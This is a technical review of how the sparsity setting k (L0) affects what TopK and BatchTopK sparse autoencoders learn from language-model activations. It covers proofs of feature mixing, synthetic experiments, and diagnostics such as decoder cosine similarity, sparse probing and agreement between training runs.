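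Finding the best balance is harder because the differences are small. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in the number of nested levels, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably separated the variants, and four of those were reconstruction measures. On standard sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed. The 0.75 result is more trustworthy than a single comparison because it is based on ten seeds, but the exact value may not hold for other models or dictionary sizes.

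Other proposals try to reduce absorption without relying on this balance. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts patterns of word co-occurrence during training, and reports less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty that encourages the autoencoder to select latents consistently across inputs, and reports less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. A lower absorption rate does not show whether hedging has increased, so these methods also need a test like the one with 64 added latents.

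## What the latents learn when k is too small or too large

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025; ICML 2026) that if k is too small, even a dictionary with one latent for every feature can learn the mixed directions of feature hedging. They also argue that L0 has a correct value, that a value above or below it produces wrong features, and that most autoencoders in use have an L0 that is too low. They base the last claim on language-model experiments and a measure of how similar the decoder directions are to one another, and the rest on a proof and synthetic data.

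### One place for two features

The proof begins with two perpendicular features, A and B, each of strength 1 when present. The autoencoder has two latents and k = 1. It has no bias terms, and its weights are tied, so each latent uses the same direction to score the input and to rebuild it. P₁ is the probability that A occurs alone, and P₁₂ is the probability that A and B occur together.

The correct dictionary has one latent for A and one for B. It reconstructs either feature perfectly on its own, but on A + B it can keep only one latent, so it loses the other feature and has a squared error of 1. Now leave the B latent as it is and change the direction of the other to αA + (1 − α)B, scaled to length 1. The average error becomes

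$$E(\alpha) = \frac{P_1(1-\alpha)^2 + P_{12}(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}.$$

With P₁ = P₁₂ = 0.4, and neither feature present in the remaining 20% of inputs, the results are:

| Direction of the first latent | Error on A | Error on A + B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6A + 0.4B | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |

The mixture does worse on A alone but gains far more on A + B. An α of 0.6 is close to the best, since the minimum is about 0.153 at α = 0.62.

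In this example, B never appears without A, just as "elephant" never appears without "animal", so an absorbing dictionary with the latents A and (A + B)/√2 would have no error. This dictionary is outside the family of mixtures that the proof compares, but it still mixes the two features, so the theorem's conclusion holds. However, the example is a poor guide to features that are only loosely correlated.

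### Why the correct dictionary is not a minimum

A second theorem in *Sparse but Wrong* covers any number of perpendicular features and any k. Suppose that, on some inputs, latent i is selected while feature j is present but overshadowed. Tilt the direction of latent i slightly towards feature j:

$$d_i = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}.$$

With both features at strength 1 and a tilt of ε = 0.1, the part of the error that depends on these two features changes as follows:

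| Input | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Latent i active, feature j overshadowed | 1 | 0.802 |
| Latent i active, feature j absent | 0 | 0.010 |
| Latents i and j both active | 0 | 0.020 |
| Latent i inactive | no change | no change |

One overshadowed case pays for 20 cases in which feature j is absent, or for 10 in which both latents are active. The gain is proportional to ε, but the costs are proportional to ε², so a smaller tilt pays off even if overshadowing is rarer. The slope of the average loss at ε = 0 is

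$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P(\text{overshadowed})\; E[m_i m_j \mid \text{overshadowed}],$$

where m_i and m_j are the strengths of the two features. The slope is negative whenever overshadowing happens at all. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, and gradient descent would leave it even if training started there.

The condition holds if any input contains more than k features, and setting k to the average number of features does not prevent this. If five features each occur independently in 40% of inputs, the average input contains two, but 32% of inputs contain three or more. According to the theorem, a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 would still tilt its latents. The theorem gives only the direction of the first step. If a feature is faint or seldom overshadowed, the slope is close to zero and the latents may barely move.

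### The sign of the mixing

Both strengths are positive, so the slope is negative for every pair that meets the condition, and only a positive tilt lowers the error. This holds even for anti-correlated features, which occur together less often than chance would predict, so the remark after the proof that such features favour a negative tilt does not follow. In the two-feature case, suppose A alone and B alone each make up 40% of inputs and the two occur together in 4%. Independent features this common would occur together in 19% of inputs, so A and B are strongly anti-correlated. With the second latent fixed at B, the best direction for the first is still about A + 0.1B.

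According to the same remark, features only need to occur together and need not be correlated. The paper's experiments do not match the theory on either point. In data with five features, the correlation between the first feature and the other four varied from −0.5 to 0.5, while L0 stayed slightly too low. The latents for the other four features gained a component of the first feature with the same sign as the correlation, and gained none when the correlation was zero.

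The missing offset probably explains the difference. Chanin and colleagues had seen the effect of the offset b in their hedging experiments, where one latent represented A and none represented B. When B was independent of A and present in 20% of inputs, b came to include 0.2B, the average value of B, and the latent represented A alone. When B was present in 10% of inputs with A and 20% of inputs without A, the latent gained a negative component of B.

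Simple arithmetic predicts that sign. An offset containing 0.2B is right on average when A is absent but 0.1B too high when A is present, so the best latent for A subtracts about 0.1B. Without an offset, only the latent can supply B, so the best latent adds about 0.1B. With an offset, the sign depends on whether B becomes more or less common when A appears, which is what correlation measures.

With a low k, the offset can likewise absorb the average of whatever the selection drops. For a trained autoencoder, the theorem therefore seems to need the stronger condition that the missing part of feature j varies with the activity of latent i. This condition may exclude few cases in practice, because most concepts in language make others more or less likely.

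Negative mixing could be the more common kind, since most pairs of topics rarely appear together. *Sparse but Wrong* gives the example of a French poetry latent that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Researchers sometimes steer a language model by adding a latent's direction to its activations. Steering with this latent would also push the model away from Harry Potter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this helps explain the disappointing results of steering with autoencoders, but they did not test it.

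### Dictionaries trained at the wrong L0

The main experiments use BatchTopK, which allows non-integer values of L0. Each dictionary has exactly one latent per feature, and the features are perpendicular, so neither a shortage of latents nor interference between features can explain the errors.

The smallest dataset has five features, each present in 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. An autoencoder trained at an L0 of 2 learned all five features. The autoencoder trained at 1.8 started from the correct dictionary, but its latents still came to mix features, so a bad starting point was not the cause. The mixing grew steadily as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features. A second version of the data allowed the features to overlap slightly. With this data, an L0 of 1.8 distorted the latents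 too much to analyse, but the same pattern of mixing appeared at 1.9.

A blog post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, describes a similar experiment with 20 features. When the first feature is present, the other 19 are more likely to occur. The post gives a true L0 of roughly 5, but the printed probabilities sum to about 6.3, so at least one of them is probably a misprint. The largest dataset in *Sparse but Wrong* has 50 features, a random mix of positive and negative correlations, and a true L0 of 11.

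| Features | True L0 | Trained L0 | What the latents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | All features |
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 | Four latents also contain part of the first feature |
| 20 | about 5 | 3 | Latents for the ten or so most frequent features completely wrong |
| 20 | about 5 | 4 | First feature spread over all the other latents |
| 20 | about 5 | 5 | All features |
| 20 | about 5 | 6 | Slight errors with no clear pattern |
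| 20 | about 5 | 8 | Most latents completely wrong |
| 50 | 11 | 5 | Every latent mixed |
| 50 | 11 | 11 | All features |
| 50 | 11 | 18 | Some latents mixed, many correct |

At an L0 of 4, the 20-feature autoencoder no longer had a separate latent for the first feature. Instead, all the other latents included a little of it, so the autoencoder didn't have to use up one of its active latents whenever the feature was present. In both larger datasets, too low an L0 did the most damage to the latents for frequent features, which are the latents a researcher is most likely to come across when browsing a dictionary.

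### Why reconstruction plots reject a correct dictionary

Papers that introduce a new autoencoder usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and favour the design with the lowest curve. Gao and colleagues gave four reasons for using TopK, one of which was that it outperformed ReLU autoencoders on such a plot. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a companion post to *Sparse but Wrong*, identifies two assumptions behind these plots: that lower error at the same L0 means a better autoencoder, and that any reasonably low L0 is as valid as any other.

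To test these assumptions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the correct dictionary for the 50-feature data by hand. They ran it at an L0 of 5 on 100,000 samples and compared it with the autoencoder trained at that L0. The trained autoencoder, whose latents were all mixed, had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than the correct dictionary (4.88).

The correct dictionary's error is about what one would expect. The average input contains 11 features with strengths close to 1, but only five latents can be active, so the error is the sum of the squares of the six missing strengths. These strengths are slightly below 1 on average because TopK drops the weakest.

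The comparison slightly disadvantages the correct dictionary, which has an offset of zero, while the trained autoencoder could use its offset to supply the average of the dropped features. A rough calculation suggests that the best offset would lower the correct dictionary's error from 4.88 to about 4.2. This is still far above the trained autoencoder's 2.73, so the mixed directions account for most of the gap.

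The trained autoencoder had lower reconstruction error than the correct dictionary at every L0 below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where its latents had almost no relation to the true features. A training method that recovered a model's features exactly would therefore look worse than existing methods on a plot of reconstruction error that covered only low values of L0.

Such plots do not show whether the L0 values they cover are above or below the true L0, so a lower curve may reflect better directions or more effective mixing. This does not imply that TopK is worse than the designs it beat on these plots. Low error is also not a bad sign in general, because the correct dictionary reconstructs the data almost perfectly at an L0 of 11.

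Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same conflict between designs in SynthSAEBench, a larger synthetic benchmark, where Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true directions and detected features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. Strengthening the correlations between features improved reconstruction but made the latents slightly worse at detecting features, as expected if autoencoders lower their error by mixing correlated features.

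### What goes wrong when k is too high

Too high a k causes trouble for a different reason, which is that several dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly. Suppose A and B are perpendicular, some inputs contain only one of them, and k = 2. A dictionary with the decoder directions A − 0.2B and B − 0.2A can rebuild every input:

| Input | Activation of A − 0.2B | Activation of B − 0.2A | Error |
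|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.04 | 0.21 | 0 |
| B | 0.21 | 1.04 | 0 |
| A + B | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

The correct dictionary also has zero error, so the loss is the same for both dictionaries. In the wrong one, both latents are active on every input, so a researcher would conclude that B is present whenever A is. If just one latent could be active on an input containing A alone, only the correct dictionary would reconstruct that input perfectly. A tight limit on active latents is therefore useful as long as it allows a latent for every feature present.

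*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* gives the same explanation and reports that latents for rare features are degraded most when k is too high. One common feature spread through the dictionary when k was too low, but the paper found no sign of this when k was too high.

*Sparse but Wrong* concludes that too low an L0 is perhaps even worse than too high an L0, because too low an L0 damaged every latent in the 50-feature data, while many latents survived when L0 was too high, at 18. How many latents survive too high an L0 may depend on the data. An L0 of 18 in that experiment and an L0 of 8 in the 20-feature experiment are both about 1.6 times the true value, yet the L0 of 8 left most latents completely wrong. Feature recovery also collapsed in Bal's small synthetic model as k rose, so a large enough excess can ruin almost the whole dictionary.

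### Starting high and lowering k

The asymmetry is clearer when k changes during training. On the 50-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 linearly to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, then trained for another 5,000. One run started at 20 and the other at 2, both nine away from the target. The run that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

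The difference arises because L0 affects which dictionaries have the lowest error. When L0 is too low, the mixed dictionary has a lower error than the correct one, so gradient descent builds it, and it appears to be a local minimum that remains after L0 rises. When L0 is too high, wrong dictionaries can have an error as low as the correct one's. Their error rises above it as L0 falls towards the true value, and training can then move away from them. A longer period at the correct L0 might have repaired more of the latents in the run that started low, since that run spent only a sixth of its training there.

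Starting with a high k and lowering it is safe only if the decrease stops before k gets too low. In one run on the 20-feature data, k fell slowly from 10 to 2. The latents did not match the features at first, matched them at k = 5, and then began to mix them again as k fell further.

Makhzani and Frey recommended such a schedule in 2013 to prevent dead units. To train with k = 15 on handwritten digits, they started at k = 100, lowered it linearly to 15 over the first half of training, and then held it there. When they used a low k from the beginning, the first passes through the data assigned a few units each to a group of training images, and the rest received no updates. The same schedule might therefore reduce both dead latents and mixing, though they chose the final k to set the sparsity level, not by estimating how many features an image contains.

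Evidence from newer autoencoders is weaker. *SoftSAE* (2026) replaces the hard selection with a smooth approximation during training, and gradually lowers the target number of active latents while making the selection sharper. Removing these schedules worsened reconstruction slightly but, according to the paper, consistently across settings. Reconstruction error does not measure whether the schedules also made the features more accurate.

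Another approach is to train with two values of k at once and add the losses:

$$L = L_{k_1} + \lambda L_{k_2}, \qquad k_1 < k_2.$$

On the 20-feature data, with k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 8, weighting the two losses equally restored a separate latent for the first feature but left some mixing. With λ = 20, the autoencoder recovered every feature, although neither value of k worked by itself. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* suggests that the loss at k = 8 discourages mixing, while the loss at k = 4 excludes dictionaries that use too many latents. The method doesn't require knowing the true L0 exactly, but the two values in the experiment still lay on either side of it, and λ needed tuning.

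### Narrow dictionaries need a lower L0

The autoencoders so far had one latent per feature, which is unrealistic for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore trained others with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data. Error should be lowest when those latents represent the 25 most frequent features, and an average input contains 7.6 of these. This figure and the true L0 of 11 are both about 11% higher than the listed firing probabilities imply, probably because of how the researchers generated the correlated samples.

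Among values of k from 1 to 20, those near 7.6 gave the cleanest latents. Setting k to 11, the number of features present, would allow more active latents than the narrow dictionary needs. Even at the best k, its latents contained parts of features that had no latent of their own, so choosing k well does not prevent the hedging caused by having too few latents.

The best L0 for a language-model dictionary should therefore be closer to the number of features in an activation that the dictionary has latents for than to the total number of features in that activation. A wider dictionary for the same model should need a higher L0. SynthSAEBench fits this pattern. Its inputs contain 34 features on average, but the recommended dictionaries have a quarter as many latents as the data has features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso judged an L0 of 25 to be good for most designs.

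The benchmark also gives some reason to doubt that there is one correct L0. As with the first-letter latents in Gemma Scope, raising L0 reduced missed cases but added false alarms. No autoencoder avoided both at any L0, and the best F1 score was about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the labelled activations averaged 0.97, so the activations contained the information needed to do better.

### From BatchTopK to TopK and real activations

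*Sparse but Wrong* does not evaluate per-input TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to apply to it because BatchTopK is so similar, but an independent experiment casts doubt on this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 independent features, with an average of 20 present in each activation. They trained each autoencoder with the correct settings, 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

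| All features equally frequent | BatchTopK | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered | 3 of 3,200 | 99.9% |

BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% of all features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The correct L0 therefore does not guarantee correct features, at least when 3,200 features share 100 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this.

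Their result also indicates roughly how much the theorem matters for TopK when k matches the average number of features. About 44% of their inputs contained more than 20 features, so TopK must have dropped features often, yet it still found nearly all of the directions. The theorem assumes perpendicular features, and a cosine of 0.8 allows considerable mixing, so the two results are compatible. They suggest that occasional shortages may be fairly harmless when the average is right and the features are independent. Nobody has tested this directly for TopK by repeating the experiment with correlated features and a k well below 20.

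TopK results may differ somewhat from BatchTopK results because, under TopK, an active latent can push out another feature's latent on the same input, even if the two features are independent. This hardly happens under BatchTopK, so TopK could cause mixing that the BatchTopK experiments cannot reveal.

The idea of a true L0 is even harder to apply to a language model. All of these experiments assume that each feature is a single direction, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not study other cases. Their features also have similar strengths, so it is easy to count how many are present. Real activations may contain a few strong features and a long tail of progressively weaker ones, and the count then depends on the minimum strength a feature needs to be included.

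A reader commenting on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* asked about a related problem, a model with an almost unlimited number of features. The reply was that, hopefully, only a small number would still be active on any one input. If that is wrong, every practical k is below the true L0. The second theorem suggests that this might not matter much, because the slope is proportional to the strength of the overshadowed feature. A feature with a hundredth of the strength of the others would affect their latents only a hundredth as much.

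## How researchers check whether k is well chosen

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, and researchers cannot determine it from reconstruction error. Instead, they train autoencoders that differ only in k and look for another measurement that is best at an intermediate k. The main candidates are the angles between decoder directions, the accuracy of classifiers that use a few latents, and the agreement between training runs. These measurements are not always best at the same k.

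### Decoder pairwise cosine similarity

When k is too low or too high, many latents take in parts of the same features, which makes their decoder directions more alike. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with decoder pairwise cosine similarity, the average absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Here h is the number of latents and d_i is the decoder direction of latent i. The calculation needs only the decoder weights, not text or labels.

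Suppose A, B and G are perpendicular features of length 1, and G is a common feature. Correct latents for A and B have a cosine of 0. Some incorrect pairs give these values:

| First latent | Second latent | Absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95A + 0.3G | 0.95B + 0.3G | 0.09 |
| 0.95A + 0.3G | 0.95B − 0.3G | 0.09 |
| 0.95A + 0.3G | B | 0 |
| A − 0.2B | B − 0.2A | 0.38 |
| 0.71A + 0.71B | 0.71A − 0.71B | 0 |

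If two latents have cosines of γ₁ and γ₂ with G and share nothing else, their cosine with each other is γ₁γ₂. The measure uses the absolute value, so positive and negative mixing count equally. If only one of the two latents contains G, the measure does not change. The incorrect directions A − 0.2B and B − 0.2A, which could reconstruct every input when k was too high, clearly raise the measure. But 0.71A + 0.71B and 0.71A − 0.71B are perpendicular even though both are badly mixed, so a low value does not prove that the latents are correct.

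In the synthetic data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the average over five seeds was lowest at 11. The minimum stayed at roughly 11 when the researchers compressed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which made the features overlap. For dictionaries with only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the L0 that also gave the cleanest latents. Researchers therefore have to repeat the sweep when they change a dictionary's width.

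Mixing is much harder to detect with this measure in a language model. The proof that mixing raises the measure assumes perpendicular features, but 32,768 directions cannot all be perpendicular in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Two random directions in that space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. If every latent had a cosine of 0.1 with one shared feature, the average would rise only to about 0.0185. If only a tenth of the latents shared it, just 1% of the pairs would change. The measure can therefore detect mixing that affects most of the dictionary, but it will miss a few badly mixed latents. Related features may also have overlapping directions in the model itself, so the value at a single k means little unless it is compared with values at other k.

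### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. Each run used 500 million tokens, with three seeds per L0. On Llama, the curve had a clear minimum, as in the synthetic data. On Gemma, it rose steeply at low L0 but was almost flat over a long range of higher values, with its lowest point somewhere in that range.

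Both curves bent at an L0 of about 200, where sparse probing scores also peaked. Below that L0, the cosine similarity rose sharply. The researchers therefore look for the bend rather than the exact minimum, which means little when the curve is nearly flat. In another sweep on layer 12 of Gemma with a billion tokens, the BatchTopK minimum was at about 200, and the bend again coincided with the best probing scores.

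An L0 of 200 is several times the 16 to 64 that Bussmann and colleagues used on the same model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also collected the recorded L0 of autoencoders listed in both SAELens, a training library, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Most of these values were below 100, which is the main evidence for their claim that researchers usually set L0 too low.

However, the evidence covers only a few layers of two small models, and the idea of using the bend came from some of the same curves that support it. The public autoencoders differ in model, layer and width, so a target of 200 to 250 for one layer of Gemma does not show how far each of them is from its own target. None of the sweeps used per-input TopK.

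They consider the measure more reliable for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding the best one, because some curves have broad minima. They also acknowledge that it does not always agree with sparse probing, particularly at high L0. They recommend using it alongside other tests and think it is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where labelled probing tasks may not exist.

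### Why an automatic search needed so much tuning

A sweep requires a full training run for each value of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to avoid this by adjusting L0 during a single run:

1. Start with an L0 that is probably too high.
2. Every 100 training steps, measure c_dec, averaged over the last ten steps, and then change L0 slightly.
3. At the next measurement, divide the change in c_dec by the change in L0 to estimate the slope.
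4. Bias the estimate by a tenth of its size, to keep L0 falling where the curve is almost flat.
5. Pass the result to the Adam optimiser, which updates L0.

The published formula for step 4 makes the slope more negative. Ordinary gradient descent would then raise L0, so the sign is probably a misprint.

The search worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The decoder takes many steps to respond to a new L0, so each measurement partly reflects the old one, and the search can easily overshoot. If it does, latents that become mixed may not recover. The measurements are also noisy, and the slope near the right L0 is shallow. How quickly and strongly the search changed L0 depended on the starting L0, the bias, Adam's learning rate, and the smallest and largest permitted changes. With so many settings to tune, an ordinary sweep may be less work.

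### Sparse probing across a sweep

Sparse probing uses texts with known labels, such as whether a passage is in French. The researcher encodes the texts with the autoencoder, picks the few latents that best separate the two classes, and trains a classifier on their activations. The classifier's F1 score on new texts measures how well those latents detect the concept. The researcher repeats this for many concepts at each k and plots the scores against k. A good k is near the peak of the curve. Papers often call the test "k-sparse probing", but that k is the number of latents the classifier may use, not the k in TopK.

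The sweeps on Gemma and Llama used more than 100 tasks that Kantamneni and others assembled. Probing has an advantage over decoder cosines because it uses the latents' activations. If stronger latents push a feature's latent out of the top k, the classifier can miss the concept on that input, even if the latent's direction is perfect.

F1 scores can differ little between values of k. At layer 12 of Gemma, where the classifiers used 16 latents, the plotted scores run from roughly 0.78 to 0.84. A classifier with 16 latents can also compensate for a poor dictionary. If a concept is spread over five latents, the classifier can add them up, but a person looking at any one of them would still see a mixture. Allowing only one latent makes the test stricter but noisier, as Chanin's comparison of Matryoshka variants showed, so a peak that appears with only one seed may be due to chance.

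The best k also depends on the concepts. In the first-letter tests on Gemma 2 2B, the best F1 scores came at an L0 of roughly 100 or less. Those autoencoders used JumpReLU, and the test relied on one main latent for most letters, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, they show that an L0 of 200 is not best for every purpose. For example, a researcher who wants to detect deception would learn more about which k to use from a small set of labelled examples of deception than from 100 unrelated tasks.

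### Histograms of decoder projections

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also plotted the dot products between training activations and decoder directions. Most features are absent from any given input, so a good dictionary should give a narrow peak at zero. Mixing features in a latent widens the peak. For example, if an input contains G with a strength of 10 but no A, its dot product is 0 with the direction A, 3 with 0.95A + 0.3G, and −3 with 0.95A − 0.3G.

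They compared four BatchTopK autoencoders from layer 12 of Gemma:

| L0 | Shape of the histogram |
|---|---|
| 10 | Wide peak around zero |
| 200 | Narrow peak |
| 750 | Even narrower peak, plus a large hump at projections above 10 |
| 2,000 | Wide peak around zero |

An L0 of 750 would look better than 200 if judged only by the width of the peak. The researchers suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others, so some became purer and others more mixed. This could happen because BatchTopK applies the same threshold to every latent, and they think it helps explain why JumpReLU autoencoders did better at high L0. They did not examine the latents that produced the hump to test this explanation.

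TopK also applies one cutoff to all latents on a given input, so it could have the same problem, in which case no single k would suit the whole dictionary. The histogram can show this, while an average such as c_dec hides it. However, there is no standard for how narrow the peak should be, and interference between overlapping features widens it at any k.

### Do two training runs find the same latents?

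If latents correspond to features of the model, two autoencoders with different random starting weights should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training TopK autoencoders on the output of Pythia-160M's sixth feed-forward layer. Both autoencoders had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

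Paulo and Belrose first had to pair up the latents from different runs, because the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity, and ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. When they compared nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a run still had no counterpart in any of the others. In Llama 3 8B, two runs with 131,000 latents had 30% of their latents in common.

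Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They also used the Hungarian algorithm, but they averaged the absolute decoder cosines over all h pairs:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{h} \sum_{i=1}^{h} |\cos(d_i, d'_{\sigma(i)})|$$

σ(i) is the partner of latent i in the other run. The metric's name stands for pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents scored 0.82 on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, and those with 65,536 latents scored 0.79 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. These scores are far above chance, since among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with it.

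The two results conflict less than they seem to. If 60% of latents had partners with a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had partners at 0.5, the average would be 0.77, but only 60% would count as shared. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to agree. The different measures probably don't explain the whole difference, because 83% of the matched pairs in one of Song and colleagues' comparisons on Pythia had a decoder cosine of at least 0.58.

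Song and colleagues also used settings that favoured agreement. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as dictionaries became wider and as k rose. Song and colleagues used half as many latents on Pythia, tried k from 20 to 640, and reported the value with the highest agreement. However, they trained on a sixteenth as many tokens, which should have lowered agreement, since Paulo and Belrose found that overlap grows with training. A TopK autoencoder can therefore reach a score of about 0.8, but one trained at an arbitrary k and width may not.

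### What agreement can reveal about k

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the agreement latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with k = 64 on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In a comparison of several values of k, all with 16,384 latents, they found:

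| k | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

Agreement fell with every increase in k, even though reconstruction improved. BatchTopK at 64 gave almost the same figures as TopK. Song and colleagues also found the highest agreement for TopK on Pythia at k = 20, the lowest value they tried.

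Choosing k by agreement alone would therefore often give a low k. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Song and colleagues found the best agreement for both TopK and BatchTopK at k = 80 (the nearest values tested were 40 and 160). But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that decoder similarity for BatchTopK on the same layer was lowest at an L0 of about 200.

If k is too low, every training run may learn the same wrong latents, each mixing several features. The mixing depends on how often features occur together in the data, which is the same for every run, so two runs could agree perfectly and both be wrong. When k is too high, several dictionaries fit the data equally well, and different starting weights can lead to different ones. Falling agreement between runs can therefore be a sign that k is too high, but high agreement does not show that k is high enough.

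Song and colleagues partly recognise this, advising that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean k is too low. Elsewhere they argue that agreement falls when k is at either extreme, but the sweep they cite measured how well the latents matched the true features of synthetic data, not agreement between runs. The match was best when k was 8, the number of features present. It fell sharply below that value and gradually above it, so they recommend setting k to 1.2 to 1.5 times the estimated number of features.

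The advice agrees with the results in *Sparse but Wrong*, but the experiment supports it only weakly. As described, it put 40 features into eight dimensions. With k = 8, almost any eight latents could reconstruct any input exactly if activations could be negative, so low error would not favour the true features. A random direction would also have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the closest of the 40 features. Several other experiments in the same appendices used 20 dimensions, so the eight may be a misprint.

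Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect agreement from TopK. It depends on the spark condition, under which no two different combinations of k latents give the same output. This requires every set of 2k decoder directions to be linearly independent, so k can be at most half the number of dimensions, or 384 for GPT-2 small. If two dictionaries meet the condition and both reconstruct suitable data perfectly with k latents, they must contain the same directions. The theorem guarantees this with a particular set of

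$$k\binom{h}{k}^2$$

examples. With 16 latents and k = 3, that is already 940,800. In a synthetic test of that size with only 50,000 examples, TopK still matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, so the theorem asks for more data than is needed in practice. However, it also requires perfect reconstruction, which autoencoders on language models never achieve.

### Which latents reappear

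Rare latents reappear less often. In Song and colleagues' Pythia autoencoders, the average cosine similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, unstable latents were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. Automatically generated descriptions used the word "substring" for 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4.1% of unstable latents and 32.0% of stable ones. Removing random stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio meant to compensate for unstable latents firing less often. A drop in agreement between runs may therefore matter little to someone interested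 in broad concepts. But Paulo and Belrose found that many latents without a counterpart in another run had clear, accurate descriptions, so a single run can miss features worth studying.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of latents from a dictionary of 16,384, which would seldom include the 50 whose removal does the most damage. This may explain why their result seems to contradict Delisle and Tan's finding that the 50 most important latents in their GPT-2 autoencoders rarely reappeared.

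Some disagreement between runs would remain at any k. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable latents differed between runs but lay in much the same lower-dimensional part of activation space. They reproduced the effect with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. Latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. A few directions are enough to reconstruct any point in a plane, and each run can learn different ones. Longer training did not remove the instability on GPT-2, where the unstable share of latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

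### Synthetic benchmarks and random baselines

Researchers can use synthetic data to test whether a check finds a known L0, but not to determine which k to use for a language model. Chanin's test set for such checks has 35 autoencoders of five designs, trained on SynthSAEBench data at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. It also includes a perfect dictionary and three deliberately broken ones, two with random weights and one with shuffled decoder directions. A measurement that cannot distinguish the perfect dictionary from the broken ones is unsuitable for choosing k.

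The choice of measurement can change the answer even when the features are known. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on SynthSAEBench at two values of k. For each true feature, they took the cosine with the closest latent, then averaged over the features:

| Design | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

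All four did better at k = 100. If Korznikov and colleagues used the benchmark's standard data, 100 was about three times the true L0 and four times the value that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso judged good for most designs. Part of this difference may come from the measures used. An average of closest cosines ignores surplus latents and false activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also checked whether latents were active on the right inputs, and a high L0 causes more false activations. Two values of k are also too few to locate an optimum.

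Korznikov and colleagues also recommend training baselines with partly random weights on the same data. One baseline keeps the decoder's random directions fixed throughout training, another does the same for the encoder, and a third only partly freezes the decoder. These baselines help in a sweep over k because a random dictionary also reconstructs better as k rises. If a trained autoencoder improves with k by no more than its random baseline does, the improvement is not evidence of better features.

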